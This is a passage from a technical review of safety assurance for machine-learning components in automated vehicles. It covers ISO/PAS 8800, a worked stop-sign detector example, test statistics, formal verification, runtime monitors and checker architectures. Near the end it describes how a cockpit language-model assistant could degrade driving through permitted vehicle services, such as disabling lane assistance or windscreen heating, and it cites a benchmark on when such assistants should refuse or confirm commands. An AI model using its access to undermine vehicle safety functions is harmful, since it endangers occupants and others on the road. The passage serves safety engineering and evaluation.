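The phases form a loop. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation among the inputs for the safety requirements. If tests show that the network works only up to a certain fog density, the engineers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then restrict the function or add another sensor.

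Werling and colleagues point out a gap at the start of the loop. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but the existing standards don't explain how to do this for a car that drives without supervision. The conversion is easier for emergency braking because the driver remains responsible and usually brakes first.

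ISO has started work on a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), a project registered in October. It covers general requirements and the lifecycle, and allows for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning.

### A worked example with stop signs

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) works through one pass of the lifecycle. The component is a network that draws a box around each road sign in a video and names its type.

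The vehicle's safety analysis first sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, but suppose the limit is one miss in 100,000 miles and the car passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles. The car may then miss one sign in 10,000. From the picture rate, the braking distance and the way the car combines successive results, engineers derive three requirements for the network:

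- It detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- It rarely reports a stop sign where there is none, with a limit of 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

For training and testing, Hawkins replaces all three with one score, mean average precision (mAP). The network must score at least 0.90 across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

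The data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and show signs used on British roads. Each bounding box must enclose the entire sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The dataset must contain the same number of samples of each type of sign and include every feasible combination of conditions.

The available data consist of about 52,000 pictures from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team sets aside 20% of each class for internal tests and removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. The collection has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic pictures, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

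Training starts from a network built for an autonomous truck. The developers train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then assemble separate verification data with extra pictures of extreme conditions. In one test, they add more and more artificial haze until the score drops below 0.90. The chosen network stays above that limit up to a haze level of 0.5.

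### Weak steps in the example

Hawkins offers the example as an illustration and expects a real project to go through many more iterations. Several steps in the example would still need correcting before a carmaker could rely on them.

A sign detector gives each predicted box a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold above which a box is accepted. At each threshold they record precision, the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that the network finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The composite score, mean average precision (mAP), is usually the mean of average precision over all classes.

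A network that finds 91% of stop signs in the test frames, with no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.91. This meets the 0.90 limit on average precision but fails the requirement to find 95% of stop signs. Averaging over classes could hide far worse results. If 42 classes reach 0.92 and stop signs reach only 0.10, the mean is still 0.90. Hawkins's requirement is specific to stop signs, so the team would have to report the result for that class separately.

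The score is an even weaker measure of position. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, the sign is 0.75 m wide, and the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels. At 80 m, the sign is about 19 pixels wide. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still has an overlap of 0.90, but it gives a distance of 76 m, an error of 4 m.

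Hawkins proposes to show that any overlap poor enough to break the mAP limit also breaks the 1.2 m limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that every position error above 1.2 m also breaks the mAP limit, which is false in this example. It would be simpler to test the three requirements separately and use mAP only to compare candidates. Work on a technical report on metrics began in June and may provide better guidance, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

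Another problem with requiring detection in 95% of frames is that a network can meet this requirement while the car drives past one stop sign in 20. This happens if the network detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 m in 5.8 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second records 173 frames. Misses in these frames are not independent, because consecutive frames show the same sign, in the same light, behind the same branch. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about one in 10 trillion. The requirement therefore has to limit the share of signs that the car misses, as the original safety analysis did.

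The wording on false detections is also ambiguous. It could mean that the network must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, or that false signs are allowed in up to 1% of frames. Under the second reading, the network could report 18 false signs a minute from a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

The German pictures lack some British signs, so even after removing the signs that Britain does not use, the collection cannot meet the requirement for equal numbers of every British sign. A network may also perform worse abroad on signs that both countries use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) includes a small network trained on German signs. It classified 96% of German signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test used only sign types that also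 exist in Germany. Stop signs look much alike in Germany and Britain, which should help, but British signs usually stand on the left side of the road and against different backgrounds. Testing the network on a few thousand pictures from British roads would show how much these differences matter.

Finally, the haze test is meant to show that the network copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, but Hawkins gives no measurements of how well drivers cope and does not state what visibility in metres a haze level of 0.5 represents. The test method, DeepCert, was designed for image classifiers, which name what is in a picture without locating it. Hawkins does not explain how the method applies to a detector.

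### How many signs a test needs

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the network faces n independent signs. The probability that it detects all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who sees no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving for p gives approximately

p < 3 / n

To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 signs without a miss. With one miss it needs about 47,000 signs in total, and with two about 63,000. If there are 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car has to drive 300,000 miles to pass 30,000 signs, without passing the same sign twice.

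The signs also have to be independent, and many common shortcuts break this condition. Frames from one approach share the sign and the weather. Repeated drives past one sign share its position and background. Ten synthetic versions of a photograph share everything except the added rain. Survey statisticians estimate the loss from such groups with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

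where m is the number of frames per sign and r is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. With 200 signs, 150 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 400 independent ones. If the network misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1 in 130.

Developers can also spoil a test set by adjusting the network after seeing the results, because each adjustment fits the network a little more closely to those pictures. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data.

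Verification data with many extreme conditions are good for finding weaknesses, but the overall miss rate on them is not the rate on the road. To estimate the road rate, engineers have to weight the miss rate in each condition by how often drivers meet that condition. If the network misses 2% of signs in fog and 0.01% otherwise, and fog makes up 1% of driving, the rate on the road is about 0.03%. If a third of the test pictures showed fog, the unweighted rate would be over 20 times as high.

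### Combining evidence from several sensors

Werling and colleagues call the need for enormous test fleets the "approval trap". To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one serious failure per 10 million hours, testers would need to drive 30 million hours without one. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would take about ten years to cover that.

They escape the trap by testing parts of the system separately. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The team estimates each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which avoids treating a sensor without a recorded miss as perfect. The rates are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

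p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

The saving depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is hidden from all three sensors, and heavy spray can affect both camera and lidar. Without assuming independence, the 1,000 encounters would only show that joint failures happen in less than 0.3% of cases, even if none occurred. That limit is over 250 times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues support the assumption by using different types of sensor and separate training data. They also split the data by known common causes, but admit that rare failures make the remaining dependence hard to estimate. Their numbers are illustrative, not results that BMW achieved.

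The running example relies on one camera network, so it cannot use this calculation. The calculation is also less necessary there, because Werling and colleagues consider tests of the whole vehicle practical where the driver remains responsible. One example is a lane-keeping function that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support that rate.

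### Simulation and operating conditions

Pedestrians rarely step in front of test cars, so much of the evidence for emergency braking has to come from test tracks and simulation. Werling and colleagues describe a method that needs no artificial pictures. Testers re-enact a hazard on a track 1,000 times, with speeds and positions drawn from fleet data. Engineers then fit a formula that predicts how far away a sensor detects the obstacle, and the simulation draws new cases from it. It calculates the speed at impact as

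v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

where v₀ is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left when the brakes begin to act. Take a car at 50 km/h that detects a pedestrian at 15 m, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It has 10.8 m left and hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h. If it detects the pedestrian at 18 m, it stops in time. Repeating this for millions of random cases shows how often the car would collide and how fast.

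The accuracy of such a simulation depends on the measurements used to build it. In the example from Werling and colleagues, the formula explains about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as random noise. If part of that noise comes from an unrecorded cause, such as dark clothing, the simulation will spread the resulting missed detections evenly over all pedestrians.

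Simulators that render complete street scenes can test the network itself, including in situations too dangerous to stage. But the network may respond differently to rendered skin, fabric or fog than to real skin, fabric or fog. Before relying on such results, a carmaker should recreate some real test drives in the simulator and check that the network misses the same pedestrians at similar distances. Hawkins's synthetic rain and fog need the same check. Having people inspect a random sample of the images is a weak substitute, because an image that looks realistic to a person can still affect the network differently from a real one.

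Simulation helps with coverage of operating conditions, which grows quickly. Hawkins's six features have three or four levels each:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of pictures in the collection. Some combinations cannot occur, but many of the rest would have one picture or none. Supporting a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for each combination separately would take about 52 million signs.

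A common compromise is to cover every pair of levels, such as high fog with a badly damaged sign. About 20 well-chosen combinations include all 183 pairs, but they can miss problems that need three conditions at once. Hawkins's experts identified one of these, fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, and added pictures of it by hand. Engineers can use this kind of coverage to check which combinations they have tested, but they still need the statistics above to estimate how often the network fails there.

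### Searching for small changes that break the network

Robustness tests look for small changes to a picture that make the network fail. A typical search calculates how each pixel affects the score of the correct answer, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. *LipSSD* (2026) uses attacks with full knowledge of the network to study whether limiting how strongly parts of a detector can react to a change makes it more robust.

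An attack can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems with deliberately hidden failures that are hard to find with standard searches.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification covers all changes within the limit at once. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − 3b and outputs zero if the result is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0 and 0.9. A verification tool carries such ranges through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

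The ranges widen with each layer because simple bounds don't account for a and b depending on the same pixels. When the ranges are too wide to decide the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates the ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits, so large networks are difficult to verify.

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on shows which networks the tools attempt:

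| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign type when every pixel changes slightly |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

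The tools did not necessarily solve every task entered in the competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported the same overall range a year earlier, from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

Kaulen's own test problems in the 2026 competition show how much accuracy a network can lose when it is trained to be provable. They use networks trained specifically for this purpose, on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the leading tool could prove the answer for 66.0%. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified only 57.2% correctly, and the answer could be proven for 35.5%. A camera network with that error rate would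 be useless in a car, even if many of its answers were proven.

Object detectors are even harder to verify because they output many boxes. The competition includes one detector, which has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. An 8-megapixel camera image has about 3,000 times as many pixels. The property being verified requires that at least one box still identifies the object, which does not rule out ghost objects elsewhere. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets.

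The paper also describes a statistical alternative, median smoothing, which can guarantee the position and class of a box for changes to the picture up to a certain size. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the median result. The guarantee applies only to this median result, so the car would have to compute the median while driving. At 20 ms per copy, 100 copies processed one after another would take 2 seconds.

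A successful proof usually covers only one picture and others very close to it, but a picture of a pedestrian in fog differs from one of the same pedestrian in sunshine by far more than 2/255 per pixel. Some tasks use more realistic changes, but the changes have to be tiny. One set of tasks involves proving that a classifier tolerates camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Proof tools can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier robustness certifiers. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. New tools may therefore appear much faster, and a carmaker will need its own evidence that the one it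 uses is sound.

In the running example, proofs are more useful for networks other than the camera network. A small network that chooses a braking level from speed, distance and a few other numbers resembles the aircraft example, where a proof can cover a range of situations. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards, lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a method for such proofs.

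### Testing the version that runs in the car

The network installed in a vehicle is rarely identical to the one developers trained. Developers usually train the network on large data-centre GPUs with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Engineers then compress it and compile it for the vehicle's accelerator, and each step can change its results.

Compression often replaces floating-point parameters with 8-bit whole numbers. If one step of the new scale stands for 0.01, a parameter of 0.437 is rounded to 0.44, and every parameter smaller than 0.005 in magnitude becomes zero. Engineers may also remove parts of the network or train a smaller one to imitate it, and the smaller network can make mistakes that the original did not.

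Compilers merge operators and change the order of calculations, which can change the result because computers round after every step. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Differences inside a network are normally much smaller, but they can move a pedestrian's score from 0.501 to 0.499. If the tracking program accepts only objects above 0.5, it will then discard the pedestrian.

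The same effect arose in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that a failure close to the decision boundary can appear in one implementation and not in another. The organisers settled disputes by fixing the software versions and processor type, and by treating output differences of up to 0.0001 as a separate category. A proof about the network running on a workstation therefore does not automatically hold for the same network on the vehicle's chip.

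ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to identify the differences between the development and target environments and assess how they affect safety. An ISO draft lists topics for this work, including compression, imitation by a smaller network and analysis of differences, but the carmaker still has to design the tests.

A sensible start is to run the same pictures through the original and compiled networks and compare the detected objects picture by picture. Comparing only the totals is risky. If compression makes the network lose 1% of the pedestrians and detect another 1% that the original missed, the detection rate stays the same, but the lost ones might all be distant children. The comparison needs no labels, so a carmaker can use millions of ordinary fleet pictures and have people examine only those where the results differ.

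The final measurements of missed pedestrians, false detections and distance errors must come from the compiled network running on the target chip. The test should include the chip's own image processor, since resizing images or correcting colours differently changes the network's input. The assistant should be running at the same time because it can delay detections, and a detection that arrives too late counts as a miss. If an update changes the network, the compiler or the accelerator's software, these results no longer apply to the system in the car.

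### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving network turns images directly into a path, so it may not output a list of signs or pedestrians. Without that list, engineers can't require that a pedestrian's reported position be within 1.2 m of the true position. They have to specify how the car behaves instead, for example that it stops before the line or leaves 1.5 m of space beside a cyclist.

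Such requirements are harder to test on recorded pictures. A car can safely pass a parked van in several ways, so a path that differs from the human driver's may be just as good. The network's actions also change what the camera sees next. If the network would have braked a second earlier than the recorded driver, every later picture shows the street from the wrong place. Developers therefore need either real driving or a simulator that redraws the scene after each action, and a simulator again raises the question of whether the pictures are realistic enough.

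A vision-language-action model like the one in the D19 adds language to the input space, so its engineers also have to decide which instructions the model may receive and test whether rewording an instruction changes the path.

A partial remedy is to train the network to output detected objects alongside its path. Engineers can then test these detections as they would for the camera network. However, a correct detection does not prove that the path depends on it. To check, engineers can add or remove a pedestrian in a simulated scene and see whether the path changes. This test can reveal that the network ignores pedestrians in certain scenes, but it cannot establish a failure rate for all roads.

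Engineers also can't use the three-sensor calculation inside a single network, because it has no separate channels whose miss rates they could measure and combine. If there are no independent channels around the network either, the carmaker has to test the network's driving as a whole, and a target of one serious failure in 10 million hours again requires about 30 million hours of testing without a serious failure.

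## Limiting what AI outputs can do to the vehicle

A carmaker can limit the harm a wrong output does even if it cannot prove that its camera-based neural network finds every pedestrian. Carmakers usually do this by putting a simpler program between the network and the brakes. This program decides what the car does, and engineers can develop it to a high safety grade because it is small.

### A proposer and a checker

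The learned component proposes an action. A checker compares the proposal with fixed rules and accepts it, limits it or replaces it with a safe action. Lui Sha pioneered this design for control systems under the name Simplex. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the three parts doer, checker and fallback.

According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the checker can guarantee safety only if its test never passes an unsafe action and it always has a safe action left. The second condition is harder to meet. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h when the checker first detects a pedestrian 5 m ahead, no action can prevent the collision, so the checker has to step in while there is still room to stop.

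With ASIL decomposition, the network can then have a lower safety grade than the braking function. In the running example, this works well against unwanted braking, because the checker can block or weaken the braking request if the network reports an object that isn't there.

When the network misses a pedestrian, it sends no request, so the checker has nothing to block. To cover that case, the checker needs its own information about the road and the authority to start braking.

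Bansal and colleagues tested such a checker in a driving simulator. They made a driving network behave as if it had missed an obstacle in its lane, and the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With a checker that looked for obstacles in lidar data using geometry instead of a neural network, the car stopped in time in all ten. The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

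### One braking request, step by step

Suppose the car in the running example also has a radar. The table follows one braking request from the camera to the brakes, with illustrative time limits.

| Step | Check | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera delivers a picture | The picture is new, undamaged and not black | One picture every 33 ms | Skip the picture |
| The network lists objects | Sizes, scores and distances are possible values | 33 ms after the picture | Predict positions from earlier pictures |
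| The tracking program follows them | Each object moves in a physically possible way | 5 ms | Keep the object for a few more pictures, then drop it |
| The checker judges the request | Speed, distance and radar data justify braking | 5 ms | Allow only mild braking |
| The network in the car carries the request | The counter and checksum are correct | 10 ms | Discard the request |
| The brakes' control unit acts | Strength and duration stay within fixed limits | Start at once | Cap or ignore the request; the pedal still works |

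If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the request reaches the brakes 53 ms after the camera took the picture. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.74 m in that time, before the brakes have built up any force. Each message should carry the time of the original picture so that later steps can reject old data. Srinivasaraghavan proposes specifying these time limits in timing contracts, which cover the variation in delay as well as its maximum.

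The tracking program's fallback needs its own limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. Keeping undetected objects in the tracker for longer would bridge longer gaps, but it would also make the tracker keep objects that aren't there for longer.

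If too many images or results are missing, the computer should switch off emergency braking and tell the driver. The limits in the brake control unit still apply if the whole central computer malfunctions.

### What runtime monitors check

A runtime monitor is the part of the checker that decides whether something is wrong. Carmakers can combine several kinds.

Plausibility checks can compare detections across sensors. If the camera reports a pedestrian at 15 m, the radar should usually show something at about the same distance. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reverses the usual roles. The radar finds a target, and the camera only has to confirm that an obstacle is there, without identifying it.

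**Physical limits.** An object that moves from 15 m to 25 m between two pictures would have to travel at 300 m/s, so at least one of the distances is wrong. The checker can also calculate the deceleration needed to stop before an object at distance d:

a = v² / (2d)

At 50 km/h, stopping before an object 12 m ahead requires a deceleration of 8 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. Stopping before an object 40 m ahead requires only 2.4 m/s², which does not justify emergency braking.

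**Safe-distance rules.** The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its minimum following distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rule assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car needs a reaction time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

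Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 6 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s², the distance grows to 29 m.

The arithmetic is simple enough to verify fully, but the distance and the other car's speed come from perception. In the motorway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), cars that overestimated distances by 20% braked half a second later on average. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the validity of any monitor depends on whether the data it reads is correct.

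**Uncertainty estimates.** Low confidence scores from the detector could serve as a warning, but not for missed objects, because an overlooked pedestrian may have no box and so no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that raised an alarm when a lidar detector's highest score was low. It did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects with high scores. The paper's own monitor uses simple statistics from inside the detector over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed something ahead.

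**Detection of unfamiliar inputs.** A picture may differ so much from a neural network's training data that the network's answer deserves little trust. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. The first uses the aircraft's position and angle to check whether it is within its operational design domain. The second compares the picture's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with those of the training pictures. The third looks for unusual values inside the network.

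End-to-end driving networks need monitors that check the planned path. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a planner's internal data whether its path will lead to a collision (*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). For models that also describe their plans in words, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the path matches the description. A model that fails to detect a cyclist could still pass this check, because its description of a clear road would match its plan to drive straight on.

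### Measured detection and false alarms

To evaluate a monitor, engineers must determine, independently of the monitor, when it should have intervened. They must also account for how the monitor changes events, because accidents it prevents don't appear in the data. They can, for example, record simulated drives without the monitor and replay them with it switched on.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes another system in the next table, an emergency brake added to a learned driver in a simulation contest. Its developers first tested the brake on recorded drives.

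| Monitor | Dangerous cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, cautious setting | 50% of frames with a missed object | 24% of the other frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, sensitive setting | 90% of frames with a missed object | 64% of the other frames |
| Dario and colleagues, three monitors together | 48% of pictures with an error | 39% of the other pictures |
| Xiong and colleagues, cautious setting | 34% to 54% of collision episodes | One every 2 minutes |
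| Xiong and colleagues, sensitive setting | 71% to 84% of collision episodes | One every 30 seconds |
| *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, first version | 38 of 41 front collisions | In 29 of 46 drives without a collision |
| *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* | 33 of 33 staged threats | In 3 of 3 sessions without a threat |

None of these monitors could trigger full braking by itself in a car on sale. With the cautious setting from Yatbaz and colleagues, only about 27% of alarms would be correct, because frames without a missed object are far more common than frames with one. Their test covered missed road users up to 50 m ahead. Xiong and colleagues had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. The radar test included only 33 threats, so even with no misses, it would show with 95% confidence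 only that the system misses fewer than about 9% of threats.

Combining monitors catches more errors, but their false alarms also add up. Each of the three runway monitors caught 20% to 23% of the errors alone. Together they caught nearly half, so they mostly found different errors. In the heaviest artificial fog, the picture monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the pictures that the network had handled correctly. This effectively switched the function off in fog, which may be acceptable if fog is rare and the driver knows about it.

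A simple way to reduce false alarms is to react only when a warning lasts. In *LSRE* (2025), a filter of this kind cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. At 30 frames a second, a 0.98% rate would still produce over 1,000 frames with false alarms an hour.

A production system does much better. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned emergency brake that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has installed in hundreds of thousands of cars. The paper reports more than 100 correct activations for each false one, and 35% more distance driven without an accident than with a rules-only system. All of its authors work for Li Auto. The ratio doesn't show how often a driver experiences a false activation, because that also depends on how often the cars brake correctly. A ratio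 of 100 to 1 means one false activation every 5 million km if the cars brake correctly once every 50,000 km, but one every 500,000 km if they brake correctly once every 5,000 km.

Li Auto's result is a problem for designs in which a simple rule makes the final decision. If a learned trigger performs better than the rules, a checker that strictly enforces those rules would lose part of the benefit. The checker's limits therefore have to be wide enough to stop only requests that are clearly wrong.

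### Shared blind spots and needless braking

The main objection to checkers is that they also depend on perception, because they need information about what is on the road. A checker that uses the camera network's object list cannot detect a pedestrian missing from that list.

*RAMS* (2026), for example, describes a system that saves computing power by running a small object detector and switching to a larger one when the small one finds a pedestrian or cyclist. But the smallest detector found only 24.2% of them, so this safety rule took effect in only about 24% of the frames that contained one.

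The collision monitor from Xiong and colleagues has a milder form of this weakness. Depending on the planner, 11% to 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

Bansal and colleagues prove a general version of the objection. Suppose one program prepares the sensor data for both the main detector and the checker. If that program fails and the main detector fails with it, the probability of an unsafe action is

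P = f₁ × f₃

where f₁ is the probability that the detector's fault affects the car's action and f₃ the probability that the faulty data also mislead the checker. With separate data, f₃ is zero. The checker therefore may not use anything that the main detector also depends on.

The opposite error is needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers*, false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of simulated motorway runs. In 38.7% of those runs, the gap was less than 1.2 seconds after the false braking. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, the false alarms came mainly from parked cars. When a parked car is seen at an angle, its rectangular outline in the picture extends beyond its wheels and appears to block the road.

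A checker with a perfect record of avoiding collisions can still be unusable. When Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished only one of ten routes with their original checker, because it treated every nearby object as a danger.

### Testing the replies

Diverse sensors are the most convincing way to address shared blind spots. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) built a separate braking channel with its own lidar low on the front of the car. The channel is meant for cheap hardware such as microcontrollers. It calculates the strip of road that the car's body will cover and looks for obstacles only there, so parked cars beside the strip don't trigger it. They compared this strip with two simpler shapes in simulated turns with an obstacle at the outer edge. Only with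 this strip did the channel detect the obstacle every time and always leave enough room to stop. With one of the simpler shapes it detected the obstacle too late, and with the other it often missed it.

The channel still depends on the main computer for the planned path. If that path is wrong, or the car doesn't follow it, the channel monitors the wrong strip of road.

Bansal and colleagues accept a similar dependence to reduce needless stops, letting the checker use lane markings detected by the driving network because lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection. The car then finished seven of ten routes instead of one, usually by easing off the accelerator where it had braked before. But the proof only covers cases where the lane detection is correct. Both outputs come from the same network and the same sensors, so heavy spray could corrupt both at once.

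A carmaker that uses two sensors has to decide what the car should do when they disagree. Suppose the camera misses 2% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 3%. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, it misses about 5%. If it brakes when either one does, it misses 0.06%, but it also brakes for every false detection from either sensor.

**Limited authority** is a compromise. The checker could limit braking to 3 m/s² until an object has appeared in camera images for 0.2 seconds or the radar has confirmed it, and allow 9 m/s² after that. A false detection lasting 0.2 seconds would then slow the car by only about 2 km/h, which a driver behind can easily handle.

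Limiting the car to mild braking until a second sensor confirms a pedestrian can cause a collision when the pedestrian is real. For example, if a car travelling at 50 km/h could just stop in time with full braking from the start, 0.2 seconds of mild braking first would add 1.8 m to its stopping distance, and it would hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. With no braking for those 0.2 seconds, it would hit at about 25 km/h. Mild braking is better than waiting, but immediate confirmation by a second sensor is much better than either because it allows full braking from the start.

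Longer confirmation would filter out more ghosts, but it would also delay braking for real obstacles. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers*, ghosts that lasted less than 0.3 seconds caused 72.6% of the false braking events. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m in that time.

**Degraded modes** reduce what a function may do when the monitors detect that it may be unreliable. For emergency braking with an attentive driver, the steps might be full braking, then a warning with mild braking, and finally no braking with a message on the display. The computer should wait for several seconds of normal results before it restores the function, or the function may keep switching on and off.

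This reply depends on the monitor raising few false alarms. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that emergency braking reduces daylight pedestrian crashes by 27%. If a monitor wrongly switched the function off 39% of the time, spread evenly over all situations, the reduction would fall to about 16%. Switching the function off is safe only in the sense that the driver is still responsible for braking.

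A car that lets the driver look away can't simply switch off, but it can slow down until it can stop within the range of its remaining sensors. If the checker reliably detects obstacles up to 20 m away, and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the car can drive at up to 53 km/h and still stop for a stationary obstacle. If rain halves the range to 10 m, the limit falls to 36 km/h. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a remote control centre, where an operator can intervene when the onboard monitors detect unsafe behaviour or an unknown scene. Remote help is too slow to prevent a collision with a pedestrian, but it can help a car that has already stopped.

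### What the cockpit assistant can reach

The assistant can affect driving without touching the braking function's memory or delaying that function, by calling a vehicle service it has permission to use. For example, it could switch off lane assistance on a motorway, or turn off the windscreen heating in winter until the glass mists up in front of both the driver and the camera. Either could happen while every program on the computer is working correctly.

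*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models decide which commands to carry out. Its 202 scenarios vary the command, the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the available services. The model can execute a command, refuse it, ask for details or confirmation, leave it to the driver's own controls, trigger an emergency response, or report that the service does not exist. The correct decision often depends on the situation. If a passenger asks to unlock all the doors, the assistant should ask for confirmation when the car is parked and refuse at motorway speed.

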